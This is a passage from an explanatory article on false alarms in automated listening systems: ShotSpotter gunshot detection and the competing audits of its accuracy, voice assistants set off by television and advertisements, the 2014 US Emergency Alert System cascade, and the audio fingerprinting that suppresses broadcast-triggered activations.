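A sensor records when a bang reached it but not when the gun fired, so the software locates the shot using differences in arrival time between sensors. Suppose microphone B is 1,260 metres east of microphone A, and microphone C is 1,120 metres north of A. Someone fires a gun 300 metres east and 400 metres north of A.

| Microphone | Distance from the gun | Travel time at 343 m/s | Delay after A |
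|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 m | 1.46 s | none |
| B | 1,040 m | 3.03 s | 1.57 s |
| C | 780 m | 2.27 s | 0.82 s |

Multiplying B's delay by 343 shows that the gun was 540 metres closer to A than to B. The points that fit that description form a curve called a hyperbola. C's delay gives another hyperbola, of points 280 metres closer to A than to C. The gun was at the single point where the two curves cross. With some layouts of three microphones, the curves cross twice, and a fourth microphone shows which point is right.

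Echoes from buildings complicate this. An echo that travels 100 metres farther than the direct sound arrives 0.29 seconds late and would give the wrong location for the gun. ShotSpotter's engineers describe their solution in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021). The company installs more sensors than the geometry requires, typically 2 to 12 per square kilometre, and the software searches for the largest set of arrival times that fit one source. Echoes seldom fit because each sensor receives a different pattern of them.

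The method locates real gunshots well. In December 2018, police in Pittsburgh fired 324 live rounds from three handguns at nine places, in single shots and bursts of three. The system detected all the single shots and bursts, and located 96.9% of them to within 25 metres. Pittsburgh has an unusually dense sensor network, so the system may do worse elsewhere. The test included no fireworks or other bangs, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

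### From a bang to an alert

Each sensor first analyses a quarter of a second of sound. If the sound could be a gunshot, the software fetches two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors. It turns each recording into a picture made of small tiles, which an image classifier labels. Some tiles show the sound, while others show the time of day and recent incidents nearby. The added context provides a rough base rate for gunfire, but if some of those incidents were false alarms, it could lead to more of them.

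Human reviewers labelled the examples the engineers used to train the classifier. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no shell casings or video to check the vast majority of these labels against, and that some are probably wrong. The classifier therefore learned to reproduce the reviewers' judgments, including any consistent mistakes. The engineers also combine the results from the two sensors in a way that minimises missed gunshots, which leaves the reviewers to catch more sounds that only resemble gunshots.

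In Houston, reviewers published 5,450 of 15,449 detections, or about 35%, between December 2020 and February 2023, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024). The New York City Comptroller found that police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the bang in June 2023. SoundThinking states in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* that reviewers train for two months and must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy. The significance of that figure depends on how many of the test sounds were fireworks and how the examiners knew which sounds were gunfire.

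### Fireworks, blanks and lawful shots

Sounds that resemble gunshots include fireworks, backfiring engines and construction work. The height of a sound's source might help to identify fireworks that explode in the air, but the Pittsburgh sensors measured height poorly because they were too close to being in a single plane.

Fireworks can trigger false alerts, most noticeably around holidays. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents criminal defendants in New York, obtained the police department's records of ShotSpotter alerts and published an analysis in December 2024. Alerts rose by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that police could confirm fell. People also fire guns to celebrate, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But if gunfire alone had caused the rise, police should have confirmed roughly the same share as usual, unless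 busy officers searched less thoroughly. ShotSpotter has a mode to suppress fireworks alerts on major holidays. Even so, more than one in ten alerts in Boston were for fireworks, according to an analysis by the ACLU of Massachusetts that Brooklyn Defender Services cites.

Other alerts are for real shots in harmless settings, such as blanks at a military funeral or on a film set, or live rounds at a lawful shooting range. In the Pittsburgh test, for example, the officers fired into a bullet trap after securing the area, but their guns made the same noise as they would have in an attack. A classifier might learn to recognise some blanks, since they may sound different from live rounds, but it cannot determine from the sound of a live round whether the person firing was a criminal, a police officer or someone acting in self-defence. The police need other information for that, such as a filming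 permit, a camera or a call from the organisers.

SoundThinking counts such alerts as correct because a gun did go off. That is fair if the product is meant to detect gunfire, but a city that buys it to find gun crime would have reason to count them as false alarms. The main audits do not report these alerts separately.

### What police find at the scene

The best-known criticism of ShotSpotter comes from the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group at Northwestern University. Its researchers used the outcome codes that Chicago police report to the city's dispatch office after each response. Between July 2019 and April 2021, officers found no evidence of a gun-related crime in more than 40,000 responses to ShotSpotter alerts, or 89% of the total, according to *Research Findings*, a page on the group's End Police Surveillance campaign website. The share was 90.4% in the following year.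 The group had a side in the dispute, since its lawyers filed the original analysis in court to support a defendant challenging ShotSpotter's reliability.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reached a similar result in *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated a gun-related crime. That is 10.9% of the alerts with an outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts, the figure people usually quote. The higher figure is probably better. The inspectors kept 8,379 records tagged as duplicates in the data, and nearly the same number of alerts, 8,346, had no outcome. If these are mostly the same records, the lower figure counts many incidents twice.

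The inspectors also linked 1,056 alerts to police stops of 1,740 people. Officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts. In other reports, some officers gave the general frequency of alerts in an area as one of their reasons for stopping someone, so a false alarm can add to suspicion of people who were nowhere near the noise that triggered it.

In New York, the New York City Comptroller examined 940 alerts from June 2023:

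| Police classification | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not included in the estimate |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

The unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up 426.9 hours, or twice that in officer time if two officers attended each one. In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

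Brooklyn Defender Services analysed a much longer run of the same police records, from March 2015 to August 2024. Police confirmed 16.57% of the 75,266 alerts, recovered a gun after fewer than 0.9% and made an arrest after 0.7%. The spreadsheet marks each alert only as true or false, so an alert where police found nothing gets the same label as one where they found spent firecrackers.

These audits agree closely, but they are not fully independent. The two Chicago analyses use the same dispatch records for overlapping periods, and the two New York analyses use the same police tracking data. All four measure how often officers find and record evidence, not how often someone fired a gun.

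New York paid $45.4 million for its gunshot sensors between August 2014 and June 2023, and had committed another $9 million up to the end of 2024. That is about $600 to $720 for each of the 75,266 alerts, or roughly $4,000 for each confirmed one, not counting officers' time. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018.

### How the vendor arrives at 97%

SoundThinking maintains that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate and that only 0.5% of its alerts are false positives, meaning alerts sent when no gun was fired. It commissioned Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm, to check these figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and puts accuracy at 97.69% and false positives at 0.36%.

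Edgeworth based its audit on complaints from police departments. When a department reports a possible error, ShotSpotter's staff review the incident and decide whether an error occurred. If nobody disputes an alert, it counts as correct. The audit confirms that the company added up these decisions properly, but Edgeworth did not investigate whether the undisputed alerts were for real gunfire.

The firm tested whether clients who report few errors were distorting the result. It removed the 10% of clients who reported least often and, in another test, assumed that they reported as often as the client at the 10% mark. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. These tests would detect a problem with a few clients who rarely report errors, but they would miss a habit that most clients share, such as not complaining when officers find nothing. According to End Police Surveillance,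 Chicago police never complain in that situation.

SoundThinking replies that its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy and reduce the fees if it falls short, which gives police a reason to report false positives. New York's contract gives them no such reason. The New York City Comptroller found that it measures performance as:

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

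False positives can raise this score but do not lower it. In February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts for fireworks, its score would have been 270 ÷ 300, which meets the 90% target.

The company also argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire because it includes a recording, a time and a place. The recording can be useful evidence, especially if an independent expert listens to it. But the alert can't be used to confirm its own accuracy, because the question is whether the software and the reviewer interpreted the recording correctly.

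A similar problem affects the company's statement that people do not report 80–90% of gunfire to 911. The company cites a Brookings Institution analysis in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. The researchers used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents. If half of those incidents had been fireworks and all the calls had been about real shots, the share of gunfire reported would have been about 25%.

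### Narrowing the range

Both sides' figures could describe the same city. For example, a city might receive 1,000 alerts, of which 700 are for real gunshots and 300 are for fireworks. Officers find evidence of gunfire after 130 of the gunshot alerts and spent fireworks after 50 of the fireworks alerts, leaving 820 unconfirmed. If the police department complains to the vendor about 5 alerts, the vendor can report a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while critics can say that 87% of alerts led to no evidence of a shooting, although the true share of false alarms is 30%.

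Of New York's 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as gunfire and called 47 unfounded. If those judgements were right, between about 5% and 87% of the alerts were false. The vendor's rate of 0.5% would mean only about 5 false alerts in 940, so it looks roughly ten times too low even if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire.

Where the true share falls between those limits depends on how often officers find evidence after a real shot:

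share of alerts confirmed = share that are real × chance of finding evidence after a real shot

With 13% of alerts confirmed, all the alerts could be real if officers find evidence after 13% of real shots. If officers find evidence after 26% of real shots, half the alerts are real, and if they find it after 52%, a quarter are.

Edgeworth tried to show that the chance of finding evidence after a real shooting is low in *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, also commissioned by the company. It examined 911 calls in Chicago that reported a person shot. Only 49% ended with a gun-related outcome code, both in districts with ShotSpotter and in those without. Officers may arrive after a victim has left for hospital, and nobody updates the code later. This is a good reason not to treat every unconfirmed alert as false. But some callers may have been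 mistaken, so the chance of finding evidence after a real shooting could be higher than 49%.

A year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, allows a better comparison, because the same police force responded to alerts and 911 calls in the same area. Researchers at Duke University counted 1,447 reports of gunfire, of which police confirmed 282. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor gives the breakdown in percentages, from which these approximate rates follow:

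| Who reported the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 caller only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

When a caller and the sensors both report gunfire, it is probably real, so 44% is a rough estimate of how often police find evidence after a real shot. If the same rate applied to the alerts that no caller backed up, where police found evidence 9% of the time, about a fifth of those alerts were real. If the alerts that callers did back up are all counted as real, the share for all ShotSpotter alerts rises to a little over a third. These estimates are probably too low, because people are more likely to phone about a long burst of shots or a wounded person, and such incidents also leave more evidence than a single shot in an empty street. Still, the gap between 9% and 44% is hard to explain if almost every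 alert is correct.

In Durham, ShotSpotter also reported 26 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, while 911 callers reported 50. ShotSpotter is not designed to detect indoor gunfire, but human or system error accounted for eight of the missed incidents.

A controlled test could replace much of this guesswork. Police would fire various guns and set off fireworks at random times and places within the coverage area, without warning the reviewers. Testers could also add recordings of backfires, construction and helicopters to the reviewers' queue. An outside group would keep the record of what each sound was. The test would measure the share of gunshots that lead to an alert and the share of other sounds that do. Adding fireworks to a test like Pittsburgh's would be a simple start.

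Those two rates would not show how many alerts are false, because that also depends on the base rate. Suppose the system sends alerts for 95% of gunshots and 5% of fireworks. If there are ten fireworks for every gunshot in a neighbourhood, about 66% of alerts are real. If there are a hundred, as there might be on 4 July, only 16% are. The city would also need to investigate a random sample of ordinary alerts thoroughly, by searching again in daylight, checking cameras, knocking on doors and asking hospitals about gunshot wounds. That would take far more than 32 minutes per alert, but a few hundred alerts would be enough for a useful estimate.

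### Benefits and side effects

Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, led the largest evaluation of ShotSpotter so far, which covered Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri. His team examined about 85,500 gunfire events in Chicago from 2008 to 2019 and about 11,500 in Kansas City through 2019. According to Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* (2024), police response to gunfire improved in both cities after ShotSpotter arrived. Officers also collected more ballistic evidence and recovered more illegal guns in the districts that used it. The extra evidence suggests that at least some alerts lead police to real shots they would otherwise have missed.

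Piza did not find that fewer people became victims of gun violence, or that police solved more shootings. He told Undark he was surprised that police had not solved more cases. In Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, he concludes that Chicago's decision to cancel ShotSpotter made sense given the evidence. SoundThinking objects that no single tool can prevent gun violence and that ShotSpotter's main value is in reaching victims nobody has reported.

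The time saved by sensor alerts varies. In June 2023, New York police reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police department says the real gain is greater because people hesitate before they call. In the part of Durham with sensors, the median response time to 911 reports of gunfire fell by 1.2 minutes relative to the rest of the city. Durham officers responding to both a call and an alert gave one victim first aid that may have saved the victim's life.

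Faster responses to gunfire can slow responses to other emergencies. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) used ShotSpotter's staggered rollout across Chicago's police districts between 2016 and 2022 to estimate its effect on responses to urgent 911 calls. According to figures quoted by Tech Policy Press, with ShotSpotter in place, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to send officers to these calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later.

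Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, which allowed another test. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares emergency response times in the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in patrol areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes in those that never had. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that the analysis has no peer review or published method and doesn't account for seasonal differences. Comparing the same months in both years largely answers the seasonal objection. But response times may have fallen more in areas with sensors for other reasons, such as more violent crime and slower responses to begin with, so the result is consistent with Topper and Ferrazares's findings but doesn't prove them.

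### City decisions in 2025 and 2026

Detroit's council voted 5–4 on 30 June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). BridgeDetroit reports that the previous contract cost $7 million over four years for a system covering about a third of the city.

The council had conflicting evidence. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes a 2026 study of the system's early years in Detroit. Weekly 911 calls about gunshots fell by 42.1% after the sensors arrived, then began to rise the following year. The researchers found no meaningful effect on response times or arrests. When residents leave reporting to the sensors, alerts also become harder to confirm, because 911 calls are one of the few independent checks on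 them.

The two sides' counts for Detroit are hard to reconcile. The brief says only two of nearly 6,000 alerts led to an arrest. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate* credits the system with more than 24,000 alerts in three years and 373 arrests in 2024 alone. The different periods cannot plausibly explain the whole gap in arrests, so the two sides probably use different rules to link an arrest to an alert. SoundThinking also says police recovered shell casings after roughly 12% of alerts, which is close to the confirmation rates critics cite elsewhere.

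Other cities have kept their gunshot sensors or are considering it. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the sensors were still running in August 2026, after the contract had expired, while the city held new talks with SoundThinking (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026). Springfield, Illinois, put a three-year, $1.1 million renewal back on its council's agenda in October, a month after withdrawing it (Gardner Lara, *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal*, 2026). Murfreesboro, Tennessee, has renewed its rival system from Flock through 2028 (Pipitone, *Murfreesboro Renews Flock Gunshot Detection System Through 2028*, 2026).

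Chicago has been without ShotSpotter for more than two years and has yet to choose a replacement. In June 2026, Mayor Brandon Johnson's allies on the council questioned whether the city needed gunshot detection (ABC7 Chicago, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*, 2026). On 18 November, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). With a new contract, the city could require a blind test with fireworks before it pays for another system, and count false positives against the vendor.

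## Television, radio and other broadcast audio that sets off machines

A broadcast can set off a voice assistant when someone says the wake word or something that sounds like it. Fireworks and lawful gunshots cause similar false alarms in gunshot sensors. But a broadcast plays the same recording in many homes, which gives engineers a way to recognise it.

### How a speaker detects its wake word

A small model on the speaker runs all the time. Many times a second, it scores how well the latest short stretch of sound matches the wake word.

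When the score passes a threshold, a larger model on the device or on a server may check the sound again. Suppose the small model accepts 98% of genuine wake words and makes 20 false activations a day. If the larger model accepts 98% of the genuine wake words it receives and rejects 95% of the false activations, the two together accept about 96% of genuine wake words and make one false activation a day. Raising either model's threshold would reduce false activations further, but the speaker would miss more commands.

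A second check of this kind does little about a newsreader who says "Alexa", because the word itself is correct.

### Misactivations in 134 hours of television

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports the main measurement of misactivations, made in 2019 and 2020. The team played 134 hours of Netflix shows, with more than a million words of dialogue, to smart speakers in Boston and London, twice in each city. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up.

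The study's best-known result is a rate of 0.95 misactivations an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words, for an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during the drama *Riverdale*. That rate is based on about ten misactivations. The researchers tested 11 combinations of speaker and wake word on 12 shows, so it was the highest of 132 results and is probably partly due to chance. The table gives the worst show for some of the speakers.

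| Speaker | Wake word | Worst show | Misactivations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot, 2nd generation | Echo | *Riverdale* | 0.95 |
| Invoke | Cortana | *The West Wing* | 0.93 |
| Google Home Mini | OK Google or Hey Google | *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.60 |
| HomePod | Hey Siri | *Greenleaf* | 0.58 |
| Echo Dot, 2nd generation | Alexa | *Gilmore Girls* | 0.38 |
| Echo Dot, 3rd generation | Alexa | *The L Word* | 0.18 |

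Across all 12 shows, Dubois and colleagues report 0.40 misactivations an hour for the two worst speakers, which is probably still too high for a single viewing. For the Invoke, 0.40 is 54 distinct misactivations divided by 134 hours. But the team played the same audio in two rounds, totalling 268 hours, and counted a misactivation once whether it occurred in one round or both. The rate per hour of playing was therefore between 0.20 and 0.40, and probably nearer 0.20, because most misactivations did not recur reliably. At about 0.20 an hour, a household that has the television on for four hours a day would get a little under one misactivation a day.

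Most misactivations were short. Half of the HomePod's misactivations lasted at least 4 seconds and a tenth lasted at least 10 seconds, judging by how long its light stayed on. Ten seconds of dialogue in these shows is about 22 words. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera's record almost perfectly matched the companies' lists of recordings, so nearly every misactivation sent some audio to a server.

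Some misactivations came from phrases that resembled the wake word. "I'm sorry" set off the HomePod, which listens for "Hey Siri", and "pickle" set off speakers that listen for "Echo". *Narcos* caused the most misactivations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. For other misactivations, the team found no resemblance to the wake word and could not set off the speaker by reading the same line aloud.

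All these figures cover activations by sounds that resemble the wake word. The researchers searched the captions from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after each activation, and discarded the activation if the wake word appeared there. The study therefore does not measure how often a speaker responds to a real wake word in a harmless setting, as happened in San Diego.

The study by Dubois and colleagues includes a small count of wake words in television captions and the activations they caused. "Computer", an optional wake word for Echo speakers, appeared 60 times but caused only 12 activations, or one for every 11 hours of television. "Amazon" appeared four times and caused three activations, "Echo" appeared four times and caused none, and "Alexa" never appeared. Dubois and colleagues take the result for "Computer" as evidence that Amazon tries to avoid activations when a wake word is out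 of context. Background music or an actor's quiet delivery could also explain some of it.

### Newer assistants

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the television test on assistants built on language models. The closest recent evidence comes from a smartwatch assistant that can connect emergency calls, made for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) collected six months of inputs that the assistant could not interpret, from more than 500 users. After they removed duplicates and mid-conversation replies, 3,030 utterances remained, of which 2,138 (71%) were not meant for the assistant. Some of these came from a radio or television.

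The watch has no wake word. It listens after the user touches the screen or after it prompts them with a question, such as whether they have had a drink. Even when a touch turns the microphone on, it can pick up the television.

About 6–7% of all requests ended in a failure of this kind. If 71% of those failures came from unintended speech, it accounted for roughly 4–5% of all requests. The true share could be higher, because the data leave out any television dialogue that the assistant interpreted as a valid command. Those errors are more serious because the assistant may act on what it heard.

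### What the 2017 broadcasts did

Retellings have exaggerated the San Diego dollhouse story. The presenter, Jim Patton, said on 5 January 2017, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse,'" according to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017). Complaints followed, but Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, reported that only "a handful" of people had told the station their speakers tried to buy a dollhouse, and that Patton did not think any purchase went through. Patton had seen one email about it and heard of others, according to a copy of The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database.

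The fact-checking site Snopes found no confirmed order caused by the broadcast. Amazon told Snopes that a voice purchase requires a request and then a spoken "yes". Snopes tried to reproduce the Texas girl's original purchase on two devices and failed, although Amazon could have changed its software in the month since the broadcast. Most likely, some speakers activated, interpreted "ordered me" as "order me" and asked for confirmation, which Patton's remark did not provide.

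Broadcast audio can more easily trigger an action that needs no confirmation. Later in 2017, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* caused Echo devices across the United States to add items to their owners' shopping lists, according to *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn’t Wake Up Your Echo*.

Burger King deliberately set off smart speakers with a 15-second advertisement, first shown on 12 April 2017, that ended with an actor saying, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers and some Android phones read out the start of the burger's Wikipedia entry, which the company had recently replaced with advertising copy, according to Price (2017), in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*. Other people then edited the entry to list ingredients such as rat. Nobody seems to have published a count of the speakers affected.

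Google blocked the advertisement within hours. After that, the advertisement still activated speakers, which lit up but did not read the entry, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Price reports that Burger King got around the block the same evening by airing slightly different versions.

Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that Burger King had in effect hacked people's speakers and might have caused them to record private conversations, though no such recording was documented. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded that nothing in American law appeared to forbid such a stunt. A privacy group had already asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine always-on speakers, but the agency declined to investigate.

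### The emergency alert of October 2014

A false alarm from a broadcast can spread much further when the machines that receive it also rebroadcast it. The US Emergency Alert System lets the president and other authorities interrupt radio and television programmes with a warning. An alert begins with digital codes that identify the kind of emergency, the area and the time. When a station's equipment detects the code for a national emergency, it automatically interrupts the programme and relays the alert.

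The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters, set out what went wrong in 2014 in the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015):

1. A cable company in Washington, DC, ran a required monthly test that interrupted a critical moment of a World Series baseball game.
2. At about 8:28 a.m. on 24 October, the radio host Bobby Bones discussed the interruption on his nationally syndicated show. The programme included a recording of a different test, the first nationwide one, from 9 November 2011. It contained the real code for a national emergency.
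3. Equipment at some other stations detected the code and relayed it as a live alert.
4. Further stations picked up those relays and sent out the alert themselves, which produced a cascade across several states.

According to an FCC press release (2015), the show went to more than 70 affiliated stations, and the false alerts appeared on televisions as well as radios. The codes were genuine signals in a harmless setting, like the presenter's "Alexa".

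Unlike a spoken wake word, the recording included a date in its codes, 9 November, which did not match the day it aired, 24 October. The FCC found that some equipment failed to reject the recording because a "strict time" setting was not in use.

Even that setting can fail, because the codes give the day and time but not the year. SBE Chapter 36's *Check Your EAS Set-up* (2014), a notice from a group of broadcast engineers, warned that some units might have stored the false alert and could send it again on 9 November, when its date would become valid. The FCC also advised stations to check their equipment for stored copies.

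The broadcasters' trade association, NAB, reasonably argued that the stations that relayed the alert had followed the FCC's rules, which required them to air a national alert immediately. The FCC had also stated that equipment must do so whatever the release time in the message. This approach puts speed ahead of checking, but without it, a station whose clock was wrong might block a real warning of an attack.

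After the incident, the FCC and the disaster agency FEMA both favoured the stricter check. In *IPAWS EAS Feed Notifications (inappropriate EAN)*, Lucero, head of engineering for FEMA's public warning system, advised stations not to forward alerts whose codes did not match the current date and time. iHeartCommunications, which owned the show's distributor, paid a $1 million penalty. It also agreed to turn on strict time at all its stations by August 2015 and to remove alert tones from its audio libraries.

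A date check cannot establish who sent an alert, and a forger could use today's date. In 2018 the FCC adopted rules that require some authentication and validation of alerts and the reporting of false ones, according to the Federal Register (2018). The changes to the section on alert decoders took effect in August 2019.

### Recognising the recording

Voice assistants have no date code to check, but they can compare the sound with known broadcasts. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name* explains how Amazon does this with acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of recordings.

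The software measures the sound's energy in several frequency bands over a series of short, overlapping time windows. It then compares each pair of neighbouring bands across two successive windows. In the standard version, each comparison yields a 1 if the difference between the bands has grown and a 0 if it has shrunk. For example, if one band exceeds the other by 5 units and then by 2, the result is 0.

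The four measurements are logarithms, so turning up the television adds the same amount to each and leaves the result unchanged. A television with weak bass lowers a band by the same amount at both moments, which doesn't change the result either. This helps the software match a recording even though it sounds different from one living room to another.

The software compares two fingerprints by counting the bits that differ. Two separate utterances of "Alexa" differ in about half their bits, as random sequences would, while two copies of the same recording differ in far fewer. Suppose the software declares a match when no more than 35% of the bits differ. If the bits were independent, two unrelated 100-bit fingerprints would match by chance about once in 570 comparisons, and two 400-bit fingerprints about once in a billion. Longer fingerprints therefore produce fewer false matches, and Amazon's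 system collects more audio before it declares a match in a noisy recording.

Most Echo speakers store audio fingerprints of a few advertisements that Amazon expects to be on air, and a match can keep the speaker from activating. Amazon's computers also check the audio against a much larger library. A match there comes after the speaker has lit up but still stops it from acting.

Audio fingerprinting works only if Amazon has the recording in advance. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, a guide for advertisers, asks for the final audio at least 12 working days before a television campaign. It also asks for three seconds of distinctive sound on each side of the word "Alexa", because silence gives the software little to match. The guide says there is no reliable way to prevent an Echo from activating when the advertisement plays on that Echo.

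To detect broadcasts it does not already know about, Amazon compares the audio of each request with a fraction of the others that arrive at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a broadcast and ignores it. Two people giving the same command would not match, because their recordings differ. The system also keeps the new fingerprint for a while so that it can recognise the broadcast if it reaches other homes later.

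The method works best for large audiences. If 20 speakers responded to a local news programme and the system compared each request with a tenth of the others, it would have only about a 58% chance of finding the two matches it needs for a given request. With 200 speakers, it would almost certainly find them.

Amazon said in a February 2018 post, quoted in *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn’t Wake Up Your Echo*, that these on-the-fly fingerprints work on "as many as 80 to 90 percent" of devices. Fortune (2018) repeats the figure. It is Amazon's own estimate, and "as many as" suggests that it applies under good conditions. At that rate, if a million speakers picked up a live remark on a popular show, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond.

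### Live voices and speech meant for the device

Fingerprints can't help when only one household is watching a film that Amazon has never processed. A more general approach is to work out whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker or a person. VentureBeat describes an Amazon system that uses a sound's frequencies and the times at which it reaches the Echo's several microphones. The timing helps distinguish moving sources, such as people, from stationary ones. After training on 311 hours of recordings, the system improved on an earlier system's recognition of television and other media by between 8% and 37%, depending on the type of sound. These relative figures don't show what share of television speech it still fails to recognize.

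Researchers also work on telling live voices from recordings as a security measure, because an intruder could play a recording of the owner's voice. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) is one example. But a strict test for live voices would also reject people who speak through a speech synthesiser, some of whom may depend on voice control more than most people do.

Another approach is to judge whether the speaker meant to address the device. Apple researchers have pursued this partly to let people give commands without a wake word. *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes the task as separating voice commands from background speech and household sounds. In *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024), Wagner, Churchill and colleagues gave a language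 model both the audio and the speech recognizer's output.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the same share of real commands as it accepts of other speech. Using sound and text together reduced this rate by up to 61% compared with sound alone, and by up to 39% compared with text alone. A 61% reduction would bring a rate of 10% down to 3.9%.

The two approaches would catch different broadcasts. Patton was talking about Alexa to an audience, so a good test of whether speech is addressed to the device should reject the remark. The actor in the Burger King advertisement asked the device a well-formed question, so a system could reject it only by detecting that the sound came from a loudspeaker or matched a known recording.

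The most recent results come from *Not All Speech Is Intent*, a Samsung paper by Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026). It tested a language model that reads the transcript and decides, before the assistant answers, whether the activation was intentional. The test used 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had labelled as unintentional. The researchers then added a feedback layer. If a user says "stop" or ignores the answer, the layer records the conditions as typical of a false activation. If the user repeats a command that the assistant ignored, it records the conditions as typical of a real command being wrongly rejected. The language model uses these patterns in later decisions.

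The table converts their percentages into counts. The model suppresses the answer only when its confidence that an activation was unintentional reaches the threshold.

| System | Threshold | Unintentional activations caught (of 1,309) | Real requests suppressed (of 2,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.85 | 724 | 479 |
| Language model alone | 0.90 | 333 | 248 |
| With feedback layer | 0.85 | 565 | 156 |
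| With feedback layer | 0.90 | 533 | 149 |

At the 0.90 threshold, the feedback layer raised the share of unintentional activations caught from 25% to 41% and suppressed fewer real requests, but most unintentional activations still got through. The comparison favors the feedback layer because the researchers built its patterns partly from these same interactions. In a separate test on 180 of the language model's errors from other sessions, the layer corrected 54%. That test included only errors, so it did not measure how many correct decisions the layer would make wrong.

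The Samsung figures are shares of activations, so they cannot be compared with the hourly rates from 2020. They also combine television with other causes. Saraswat and colleagues use television as their opening example and point out that a line of dialogue can produce a clear transcript with no sign that the activation was accidental.

Smaller models sometimes filter out unintended speech at least as well as larger ones. Schneider and colleagues compared several methods on their smartwatch data. A simple classifier, working from a numerical summary of each transcript, was right 91% of the time. The best language model was right 89% of the time, and another was right only 45% of the time because it accepted most of the background speech. The language models were themselves small, and the team ran them without step-by-step reasoning to keep them fast.

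The simple classifier also rejected about one in ten utterances that users meant for the assistant. In this design, it filters only speech that the assistant has already failed to interpret, so a clear request for an emergency call would not reach it. If it filtered all speech, rejecting pleas for help at that rate would be dangerous on a device that can connect emergency calls.

### Smoke alarms on television

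Owners can test a smart speaker's smoke-alarm detection by playing a recording of an alarm, so an alarm in a film might set it off too. The speaker would then send the owner a clip, which might well include the film's dialogue.

Defences built for wake words are riskier when a device is listening for smoke alarms. Two alarms of the same model may sound nearly identical, unlike two people saying "Alexa", so a fingerprint taken from a film could match a real alarm in somebody's kitchen and cause the device to ignore it. A test for live voices would be useless because a real smoke alarm is also a loudspeaker. Checking whether many homes report the same sound at once would be safer, since house fires seldom start together, but it would not prevent a false alarm when only one home is playing the film.

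## Asking the user before calling for help

If a skier misses the warning before an automatic emergency call, the phone gets no response, just as it would if the skier were unconscious.

### The countdown on Apple devices

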